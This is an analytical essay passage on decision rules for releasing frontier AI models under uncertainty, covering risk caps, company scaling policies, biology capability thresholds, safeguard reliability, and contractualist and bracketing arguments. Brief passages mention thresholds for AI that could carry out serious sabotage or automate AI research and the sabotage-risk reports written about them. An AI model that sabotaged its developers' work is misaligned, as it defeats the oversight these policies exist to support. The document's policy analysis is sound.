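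Dario Amodei's September essay relies on the same expectation. He argues that slower progress could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, interpretability and testing, and that this work is now much more productive because better models help with it. At Gan's estimated productivity, pausing for a year at the start and moving the computing power for capability research to safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, if the laboratory then follows its original path. But a guarantee needs a lower bound on productivity, and evidence that productivity has risen doesn't provide one.

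The risk cap sets a fixed limit on danger, but the delay it causes can vary. If productivity is half of Gan's estimate, a laboratory that slows down to stay within the cap falls 25 months behind. At a quarter of the estimate, it falls 52 months behind. A government that is committed to the cap but also afraid of falling behind a rival would then have to give up one of these aims, and it would be better to decide in advance which one.

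Applying the cap also requires a single figure for the risk, and the assessors may have only a range. If they put a company's monthly risk between 0.2 and 3 per cent, the company has to slow down if they use the midpoint, 1.6 per cent, but can carry on if they use the geometric mean, about 0.8 per cent, which is under the 1 per cent cap. A regulator that follows the reasoning behind Γ-maximin would use 3 per cent. How the figure is chosen matters as much as the level of the cap, so the rule should specify the method before anyone makes an assessment. The cap also allows a large total risk, because three companies that each run a risk of 1 per cent a month create a combined risk of about 59 per cent over 30 months.

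One reason to prefer the options that control computing power is that they are easier to enforce. Regulators can detect and monitor large amounts of computing power, but to enforce a risk cap they would have to measure the danger itself. Any rule that reserves computing power for safety would still be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable.

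## Company release rules when a danger cannot be ruled out

The largest AI companies have published voluntary release policies that list dangerous abilities and the steps the company will take if a model has one. To treat such a policy as a decision rule, we need to know what triggers a safeguard, who has to prove what, and whether the benefits of release or the actions of rivals can change the decision.

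### What the policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. The other two cover AI that could carry out serious sabotage and AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research.

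For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must make "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own. For models past CB-1, it promises to keep certain protections, such as filters that block dangerous exchanges, and expects to meet the industry standard too. For AI that automates research, it promises security projects and close monitoring but can't guarantee safety.

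Anthropic's earlier promises were firmer. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In October 2024, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under the current version, it must publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. Outside review is required only if a model passes the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information readers would need to judge the risk. A separate trust can also ask for a review.

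Anthropic therefore considers benefits in its decision, and it also takes rivals into account through the comparison of risks described earlier. But the policy doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk, or which probability to use if the evidence supports a range, so two executives who followed it faithfully could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used similar thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability, and during development for any model with "Critical" capability. It allowed OpenAI to relax these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* required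 a safety case (a documented argument that the risks are manageable) before the public release of a model that had reached a critical level. Each company accepted the burden of proof but also judged for itself whether it had met that burden.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) barred it from training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The company tested whether the model could help people acquire biological weapons, using trials with human participants, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and automated tests of knowledge and skill. According to its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require the stronger set of protections known as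 ASL-3. It released the model with those protections in place.

For this one danger, the decision resembles Γ-maximin, the rule that compares the lowest expected value each option could have, given the evidence, and selects the option for which it is highest. Anthropic acted on the pessimistic estimates that its evidence allowed, so it didn't need to find it likely that the model had passed the threshold.

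The decision to release the model at all is different. Suppose that a release with ordinary protections has the same payoffs as Proceed in the running example, with a probability of catastrophe, p, between 0.02 and 0.30. Suppose that stronger protections reduce the benefit from 10 to 9, because they block some harmless requests, but stop a fraction e of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. A protected release is then worth

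9 × (1 − (1 − e)p) − 90 × (1 − e)p = 9 − 99(1 − e)p.

| Option | Expected value | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with ordinary protections | 10 − 100p | +8 | −20 |
| Restricted release, stopping 90% of catastrophes | 9 − 9.9p | +8.8 | +6.0 |
| Restricted release, stopping 60% | 9 − 39.6p | +8.2 | −2.9 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the protections stop 90 per cent of catastrophes, the restricted release is best at every p in the range. Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all select it, as does expected value with any single p from the range. Applying strong protections when a danger can't be ruled out therefore doesn't require a special attitude to ambiguity, as long as the protections work well and have few drawbacks.

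If the developer knows only that e is between 0.6 and 0.9, the rules give different answers. The restricted release is still better than the ordinary one at every probability in that range, so maximality and E-admissibility exclude the ordinary release. They permit both the restricted release and withholding, while Γ-maximin selects withholding. The developer can therefore be sure that the model needs stronger protections and still be unsure whether to release it.

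To justify the restricted release under Γ-maximin, the developer would need evidence that the protections stop at least 70 per cent of catastrophes. It would also have to count dangers that the protections don't affect. If p is 0.30 and an unrelated danger has more than about a 6 per cent chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, withholding is better even with e at 0.9.

Anthropic's commitment in 2025 set a ceiling on risk, and a model below the ceiling could be released however large or small its benefits. Under Γ-maximin, a company would instead compare releasing the model with withholding it, and could reject a low-risk model that offered little or release a riskier one that offered a great deal.

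### What a trial with novices can rule out

Better evidence about how much AI helps people could lower the top of the range for p. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some had help from mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. The main outcome was how many completed a core set of biology tasks.

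Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

That range includes both no effect and more than a doubling, so the trial doesn't show that the models were useless, but it does make much larger effects implausible. Suppose a developer had put the top of its range for the probability of catastrophe at 0.30 because it thought AI might make novices ten times as likely to succeed. If the probability is proportional to this factor, reducing the factor from 10 to 2.62 would lower the top of the range to about 0.08. The restricted release would then be worth at least +5.8, even if the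 protections stopped only 60 per cent of catastrophes, and Γ-maximin would select it.

The developer would need a further argument to apply the new range to its next model. The trial tested models from the middle of 2025, and companies had released much stronger ones by the time the results appeared. A more capable model might help novices with steps that earlier models explained badly, or notice mistakes that earlier models missed. The trial is a starting point for thinking about later models, but the top of the range has to rise again to allow for this extra help. The trial also has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns expert teams with money and equipment. Laboratory trials take months, so a company that releases a new model every few weeks will usually have to decide whether to release it before the relevant trial has been done.

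### Biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic often fills this gap by comparing each new model with the last. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company found only modest differences from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biology safeguards it had applied to its Claude Fable models. These seem close to what its policy prescribes for models past CB-2, which is to extend the CB-1 protections to a wider set of uses. As with Opus 4, the company chose more cautious safeguards than its judgement of the model required.

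In November Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. This arrangement can preserve some of the benefit that filters would otherwise block, but the danger then depends partly on how well the company checks applicants.

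Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which 32 participants had 16 hours to complete difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. Of these, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

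Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but wants to know what higher score would have changed it. He expects that at some point a model will improve suddenly, or someone will find a way around the models' usual failures, and he doubts that this method will detect either in advance. This is a serious problem for an argument that depends on models' weaknesses. A skilled team might supply the missing judgement itself and use the model for everything else.

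Comparing each model with its predecessor can also hide gradual change. If every model is 15 per cent better than the last, and reviewers regard that as modest, the fifth new model will be twice as good as the one they started from, though they saw no reason to act in any single comparison. A fixed threshold avoids this only if the company has decided beforehand what evidence would show that a model has reached it.

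Anthropic also changed the threshold itself in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. CB-2 had referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and it now requires a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new definition may describe the danger better, but a model that gives expert teams substantial help without replacing a specialist could meet the old definition and not the new one.

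### When the range includes the threshold

In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so needed more subjective judgements than it would like. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage for all later models clearly more capable than that one, whether or not they had reached the threshold. This follows the approach it took with Opus 4, though a report is a much weaker safeguard than a filter. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the assessment process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for later models.

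By November the dispute was over how much AI was speeding up AI research. Under the current policy, the threshold is met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation group METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not pass the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. Under the standard Anthropic used for Opus 4, a possible threefold speedup would seem to count as a danger it couldn't rule out.

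However, the two figures may measure different things. In July Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. It reasoned that a steady pace may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. A company could therefore accept that AI has tripled the speed of its research and still deny that it has met the threshold. But other obstacles might be hiding the acceleration, and progress could speed up suddenly if they disappeared.

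Outside testing hasn't settled such questions. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days to see whether it would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the results of external testing were consistent with its own conclusion. But METR states that it did not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any of its thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The test is useful evidence about the model, but Anthropic still decides whether that evidence is strong enough.

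The written policy doesn't explain every decision to hold back either. According to *Section 1*, part of a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, not because the policy required it. A company that is more cautious than its rules require can drop the extra caution without breaking them.

### How dependable the safeguards are

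The case for restricted release depends heavily on e, the share of catastrophes that the safeguards stop. Some evidence from 2026 suggests that a developer shouldn't be too confident about the lower end of its range. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors during an 11-month gap, and that the company downgraded its February verdict as a result. The gap may have done little harm, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but an estimate of how well a filter works doesn't apply to exchanges where the filter is off.

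Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers, using 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Most models changed little from early October to early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. This change probably helped biologists, but it also shows that the results of a test at launch may not hold for the model people are using a month later.

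Companies have a good reason to adjust their filters, because when filters block harmless work, people lose its benefits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic changed the model's filters to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests. The filters still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for both good and harm. If they had been blocking mostly harmless requests, the change could have increased the benefits with almost no added danger.

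A small loss of protection can still make the choice indeterminate. Suppose looser filters raise the benefit from 9 to 9.5 but reduce the share of catastrophes stopped from 90 to 85 per cent. The release is then worth about 9.5 − 14.9p instead of 9 − 9.9p. Loosening the filters is better if p is below about 0.10 and worse if it is above, so maximality permits either setting and Γ-maximin keeps the tighter one. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic was similarly cautious about hacking and chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked on reducing false alarms.

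### Making the decision-maker's understanding explicit

All these decisions require executives to judge long technical documents, often quickly, and sometimes the documents are partly written by AI. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that a convincing safety case could exist without anyone understanding it well enough to take responsibility for the decision.

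Under this proposal, companies would document this understanding and let others examine it. The document would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the company framed the decision as it did. It would have to show that the argument is coherent and rests on evidence, and explain any conflict with outside knowledge. It would also list the argument's simplifications and explain why each is close enough to the truth for this decision. The decision-maker would then write a personal statement, backed by tests of whether they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also state what they don't understand and whether it matters.

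Someone signing such a statement for Mythos 5.2 would have to defend using a 16-hour exercise to represent a project that might last months. They would also have to say which result would have changed their decision, which is what Mowshowitz wanted to know. The statement would make it harder to move a threshold after seeing the results and would show which assumptions determine the ends of the developer's range.

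Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system and the safety argument. They designed tests for decision-makers but didn't try them on anyone, so it isn't yet known whether the tests can distinguish people who understand a case from people who have only rehearsed it.

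The proposal also doesn't specify what a company should do when it doesn't understand its model well enough. Barrett and colleagues hold that neither deploying the model nor holding it back is well justified in that case. But the company must still do one or the other, so it needs to choose a default in advance.

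## Whether a permitted choice is a justified one

Maximality may permit a company to release a model even if the company can't tell whether the model is safe enough. In the running example, it permits Proceed because the probability of catastrophe, p, could be as low as 0.02, although it could also be as high as 0.30. A developer that calls such a release justified could mean any of three things:

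- Proceeding isn't irrational, given the developer's aims and evidence.
- There is more reason to proceed than not to.
- The developer can justify proceeding to the people it puts at risk.

Maximality supports only the claim that proceeding isn't irrational. It can't show that there is more reason to proceed than to hold, because it permits holding on the same grounds. Justifying the choice to other people is a separate question. If someone takes a neighbour's savings without asking and invests them in the fund with the best expected return, the neighbour still has a complaint.

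### From permission to justification

A developer might try to get from permission to justification with this argument:

1. On some of the probabilities that the evidence allows, proceeding is better than every alternative.
2. If so, it is rational for the developer to proceed.
3. A developer that acts rationally and aims at everyone's good wrongs nobody.
4. If proceeding wrongs nobody, the developer can justify it to everyone.

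In the running example, Proceed is the best option when p is below about 0.079, so premise 1 is true if we accept the developer's payoffs and its range for p. Premise 2 follows from maximality and from E-admissibility, but not from Γ-maximin. Premise 4 is hard to deny, because people the developer hasn't wronged have no complaint that it must answer. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mainly on premise 3.

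A traditional view of how ethics relates to decision theory would support that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes the view as one in which moral philosophy evaluates actions whose results are settled, and decision theory then adds the probabilities without any further moral judgement. *Risk* considers this division problematic. One reason to agree is that the decision rules in the running example use only total gains and losses, so they give the same answer whether the people who would gain from Proceed are the ones who would suffer the catastrophe or a different group.

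Suppose a fifth of the population would receive 8 of the 10 units of gain, perhaps because they own shares or can afford the best services, while everyone would bear an equal share of a catastrophe.

| Group | Gain | Loss | Expected value of Proceed | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.07 | At p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured fifth | 8 | 18 | 8 − 26p | +7.5 | +6.2 | +0.2 |
| Other four fifths | 2 | 72 | 2 − 74p | +0.5 | −3.2 | −20.2 |
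| Everyone | 10 | 90 | 10 − 100p | +8 | +3 | −20 |

The favoured fifth gain from proceeding at every probability in the range. The others lose if p is above about 0.027, well below the 0.10 at which the total breaks even. If p were 0.07, they would need about 5.4 of the 10 units, instead of 2, to break even. A developer that promised them this share before the release could answer their complaint much better, even though the promise would not change the total.

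### Consent and rights against risk

Consent could also answer the complaint. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that people mostly choose individual risks, such as eating fatty food, whereas others tend to impose societal risks on them, such as a nearby liquefied natural gas plant. Someone who dislikes the plant can at least try to move away, but nobody can move away from AI that threatens the whole world.

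But it would be too strict to require everyone's consent to every risk. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, defends a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm, but also takes account of the rights of those who impose the risks. Without some such limit, the right would lead to paralysis, since a person could hardly drive to work. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two ways to avoid this. One is to count a risk as violating the right only above some threshold, and the other is to let people infringe the right if they compensate those affected. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to such a right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

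Both remedies work particularly badly for a developer with a wide range. If the threshold were a 5 per cent chance of death, a range of 2 to 30 per cent would leave it indeterminate whether releasing the system violated anyone's rights. And if a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints don't add up to a large one. It is unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

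Contractualists disagree about how to judge complaints against risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly, each with a one in a million chance of being badly injured by falling debris. On the ex ante view, we should judge each person's complaint before anyone is hurt. Each complaint is then tiny, and travellers have a stronger one against losing air travel. On the ex post view, we should consider the complaint of the person who will end up injured. Someone almost certainly will be, so we count the injury in full, which seems to rule out flying.

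Most people find it absurd to rule out flying, so many contractualists prefer the ex ante view. Endörfer argues this view is callous about compensation. If an injury would merit $1 million in compensation, a one in a million risk of it merits only $1, and the ex ante view can't explain why an injured farmer should get more. Endörfer thinks the ex post view can explain this and needn't be as restrictive as critics suppose. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) also defends the ex post view as a live option.

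Many harms from AI resemble those from falling debris. If hundreds of millions of people use a medical chatbot, it will almost certainly give some of them disastrous advice. Endörfer's argument suggests that the developer should arrange full compensation before releasing it.

A global catastrophe is different, because it would harm everyone or no one. With air travel, each person's risk is tiny but an injury to somebody is nearly certain. With the catastrophe, the chance that somebody is harmed equals each person's own chance, p. Endörfer allows that even the ex post view might discount a harm that isn't foreseeable in this sense, so the two views may agree that each person's complaint is p times the loss of their life. That complaint is still very large, since at p = 0.02 each person's death is 20,000 times as likely as the farmer's injury, and at p = 0.30 it is 300,000 times as likely.

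### People who would lose by waiting

The developer can reply that holding back also harms people without their consent. Suppose a patient will die within a year unless the technology arrives, and has an 80 per cent chance of a cure if it arrives and goes well. Her chance of survival if it is released is 0.8 × (1 − p), or 56 to 78 per cent. A healthy person faces a 2 to 30 per cent chance of being killed by the release. The patient has more at stake at every probability in the range, and if complaints can't be added together, the number of healthy people makes no difference. Ex ante contractualism might therefore favour the release even if it endangered eight billion people to help one patient.

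Few people would accept this, and some would say that the developer harms the healthy person but only fails to help the patient. Contractualists can also answer without this distinction, because they compare a principle with all its alternatives. If a staged release would treat the patient too, she has little to complain about under Stage, and the healthy person can reasonably object to Proceed. So the developer has to show that patients need a full release, not just the technology. A company that appeals to patients' claims should also accept that those claims still hold when another product would make more money.

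The reply does show that the developer can't decide by asking for everyone's consent, because some people would refuse consent to releasing the technology and some to withholding it. People who disagree about the danger will instead have to decide together through some public procedure.

### Whose range counts

Suppose the developer has studied its system closely and puts p between 0.02 and 0.07. Proceed is then worth between +3 and +8, so the developer must prefer it to Hold. Proceed is also better than Scale back and Stage across this range, and all the decision rules select it. The developer and the public are both rational and agree about every payoff, but the public has less information and puts p between 0.02 and 0.30. For the public, Proceed is worth between −20 and +8, so they need not prefer it to Hold.

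If test results have narrowed the developer's range, the developer can publish them, and the public's range may narrow too. If publishing them would be dangerous, an independent examiner could check them. But if the developer's range is narrower because it hires optimists or hasn't looked hard for problems, the public has no reason to adopt that range. A public that had read the evidence and still insisted on 0.30 would also have to explain why. The range relevant to justification seems to be the one that people could reasonably hold after seeing what the developer can show them. This may be narrower than the public's present range, but the developer can't just substitute its own.

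People will still disagree after seeing the evidence, so someone has to combine their probability ranges. A unanimity rule could require Proceed to be better than Hold at every probability in anyone's range. The combined range here is 0.02 to 0.30, and the public can block the preference for Proceed. But a single person whose range reached 0.99 could also block it, and one whose range reached zero could block a preference for Hold. The outcome would then depend on what happens by default when people don't all agree.

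Another kind of unanimity keeps only the probabilities that appear in everyone's range. This gives 0.02 to 0.07, which is the developer's range, so the most confident party would decide the outcome. If the public's range were 0.10 to 0.30, no probabilities would be left.

Majority voting avoids these problems but needs a rule for counting people who have no preference. Suppose 40 per cent of people have the developer's range, 35 per cent have a range of 0.02 to 0.30, and 25 per cent have a range of 0.20 to 0.30. Then 40 per cent prefer Proceed to Hold, 25 per cent prefer Hold, and the rest prefer neither. Proceed wins if the undecided abstain, but it loses if going ahead requires the support of more than half the population. The second rule is more appropriate for a danger that people can't escape, because someone who can't tell whether a gamble is worth taking hasn't agreed to take it. Even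 under that rule, a majority could vote for benefits to itself at a minority's expense.

Voting is also not the only way to treat people as equals. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous essay (Impartial Partially, 2026), notes that we could instead give each person an equal veto, or an equal influence on a lottery between the options. Impartial concern for everyone doesn't determine which of these methods we should use.

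### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

If people can't agree on how to weigh a technology's most uncertain effects, they might try leaving those effects out. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a decision rule called bracketing, in which a person sets aside the consequences they are clueless about and decides based on the rest.

One of their examples puts numbers on Mogensen's choice between malaria nets and granting a wish. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. If the donor pays for the wish, resources run out with a probability of 0.3. If the donor pays for the nets, the probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, because the population may grow. (Kollin and colleagues begin this range at 0.3,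 but then the nets could never be better for future generations than the wish, and by their own definitions there would be nothing to set aside.)

The wish is worth 5 to future generations, and the nets are worth between −70 and +20 to them. The comparison for future generations is therefore indeterminate, which makes the overall comparison indeterminate too. If we set future generations aside, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

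Kollin and colleagues give two versions of the rule, and both favour the nets. In bottom-up bracketing, we consider each person separately, drop everyone for whom neither option is at least as good as the other on every probability assignment, and add up the results for those who remain. In top-down bracketing, we look for groups of people for whom, taken together, one option is at least as good as the other on every probability assignment, and we make each group as large as possible while this holds. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

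They disagree in the following case, where the probability that some claim is true could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the claim is true | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if it is false | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if the claim is true | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if it is false | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In bottom-up bracketing, we drop persons 2 and 3, because either option might be better for each of them. Only person 1 remains, so we choose A, even though B has the higher total whether or not the claim is true. In top-down bracketing, we can compare the options for all three people together, so we drop nobody and choose B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

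Impartial Partially defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that complaints belong to people rather than to totals. Person 1 can object to B, while neither of the others can say in advance that A is worse for them. This is again the ex ante view of complaints, and the same objection applies. If we choose A, one of the other two people will lose 20 units whether the claim is true or false, even though we can't say in advance which one. Nobody would lose more than 10 under B.

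Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with a above b, b above c, and c above a, because we may set aside different people in each comparison. Following such a ranking could lead someone through a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Kollin and colleagues show that they can avoid this by first ruling out any plan that is worse on every probability or that they would later have reason to abandon.

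### How to group the effects

Bracketing supports different choices depending on what we count as a single effect. DiGiovanni, a co-author of the paper, raised this worry earlier, in a passage that Impartial Partially quotes. A donor can be confident that nets save lives and clueless about everything else. But the donor could just as well be confident that the nets make one particular happy future less likely, and clueless about everything else, including the lives saved.

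Impartial Partially replies that we should divide effects by person and count everything that might happen to each one. This seems right for people who already exist, because it stops decision-makers from choosing whichever division gives the answer they want. It is harder to apply to future people because our actions change who will be born. Some happy people will exist only if we release a technology, and others only if we don't. Clifton argues that these two groups support opposite choices, so top-down bracketing gives no answer. Dividing the effects by regions of space and time might avoid this, but Clifton concedes that such regions don't seem to matter morally.

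### Setting aside moral views

DiGiovanni has extended bracketing from effects to moral views, for people who give some weight to several of them. Suppose a developer gives 60 per cent of the weight to maximising total value. On that view, Proceed is between 20 units worse and 8 units better than Hold. The developer gives the other 40 per cent to a view on which exposing people to the risk without their consent is as bad as losing 10 units. (This assumes that the two views share a common unit.) The combined result runs from

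0.6 × (−20) − 0.4 × 10 = −16 to 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 = +0.8,

so the views together give no answer. Under DiGiovanni's rule, the developer looks for the largest sets of views that do give an answer when combined. Here the only such set contains the view about consent, so the developer should hold.

The rule is top-down, and Impartial Partially objects that it lets a view with no preference by itself affect the result. If the lack of consent were as bad as losing 15 units, for example, the combined result would range from −18 to −1.2, and the developer would count both views in favour of holding. DiGiovanni had suggested that a view with no preference has no complaint against either option, and Impartial Partially argues that such a view should then be excluded at the start.

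The choice of moral views seems to matter more than the choice of version. If the developer split the 40 per cent equally between the view about consent and one on which withholding a cure is just as wrong, the two would cancel out and bracketing would produce a tie between Proceed and Hold, which a trivial advantage could break. The rule can stop one indecisive moral view from overriding all the others, but it can't settle a disagreement between views that favour different options.

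### Whether a developer can set a catastrophe aside

Bracketing gives a clear answer when the people who benefit from an AI release are safe from its uncertain effects. Suppose a medical system is certain to be worth +3 to today's patients, while its effect on people born centuries from now could be anywhere from −20 to +15. The developer sets the distant effect aside and releases the system. Because this excludes distant benefits as well as harms, the developer can't also justify the release by appealing to a flourishing civilisation in the far future.

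A catastrophe within a few decades could kill the patients themselves, so the developer has to include that risk when estimating the release's value to each patient. If everyone in the running example had the same share of the gains and losses, it would be indeterminate whether the release was good or bad for each person. Bottom-up bracketing would then leave nobody to base the decision on, and top-down bracketing would give no answer either.

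But people have different amounts to gain and lose. The table divides the payoffs of Proceed among three groups, assuming that the people within each group are alike.

| Group | Gain | Loss | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with little time left | 6 | 6 | +5.8 | +2.4 |
| Healthy people with little to gain | 0.2 | 40 | −0.6 | −11.9 |
| Everyone else | 3.8 | 44 | +2.8 | −10.5 |

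The patients gain and the healthy people lose under every probability assignment, but it is indeterminate whether everyone else gains or loses overall. Both versions of bracketing set everyone else aside. They still don't tell the developer what to choose, because the effects on the patients and the healthy people favor opposite choices, and it is also indeterminate whether those effects combined are positive or negative.

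If the developer had treated everyone except the patients as a single group, that group's result would have ranged from −22.4 to +2.2. Both versions would then have set the whole group aside and favoured Proceed for the patients' sake. The people with most to lose would have been left out of the decision because the developer couldn't say how likely their loss was. That is a strong reason to consider people individually.

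Considering people individually may not be enough if the developer divides their lives into periods. Kollin and colleagues suggest that the units should perhaps be short episodes in a person's life. If a catastrophe couldn't happen in the first year, the release would make that year better for the patients, but it might be indeterminate whether it would make their later years better or worse. The developer could then set the later years aside and release the system for the sake of the first. A patient looking at her life as a whole could reasonably refuse that gamble, so a developer that wants to justify the release to her can't divide her life in this way.

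Treating the catastrophe as a separate effect wouldn't let the developer claim to be clueless about it. Compared with holding, proceeding adds between 2 and 30 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so the developer knows the effect is bad even though it doesn't know how bad. It could be clueless about the direction only if proceeding might also make a catastrophe less likely, for instance by keeping out a more careless rival, and it would need evidence for that.

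Kollin and colleagues also suspect that bracketing, under their rule for sequences of decisions, may sometimes fail to recommend research that would make an indeterminate effect clear, even when such research seems necessary. A developer that sets aside a long-run danger might therefore see no reason to pay for a test that would later oblige it to count that danger.
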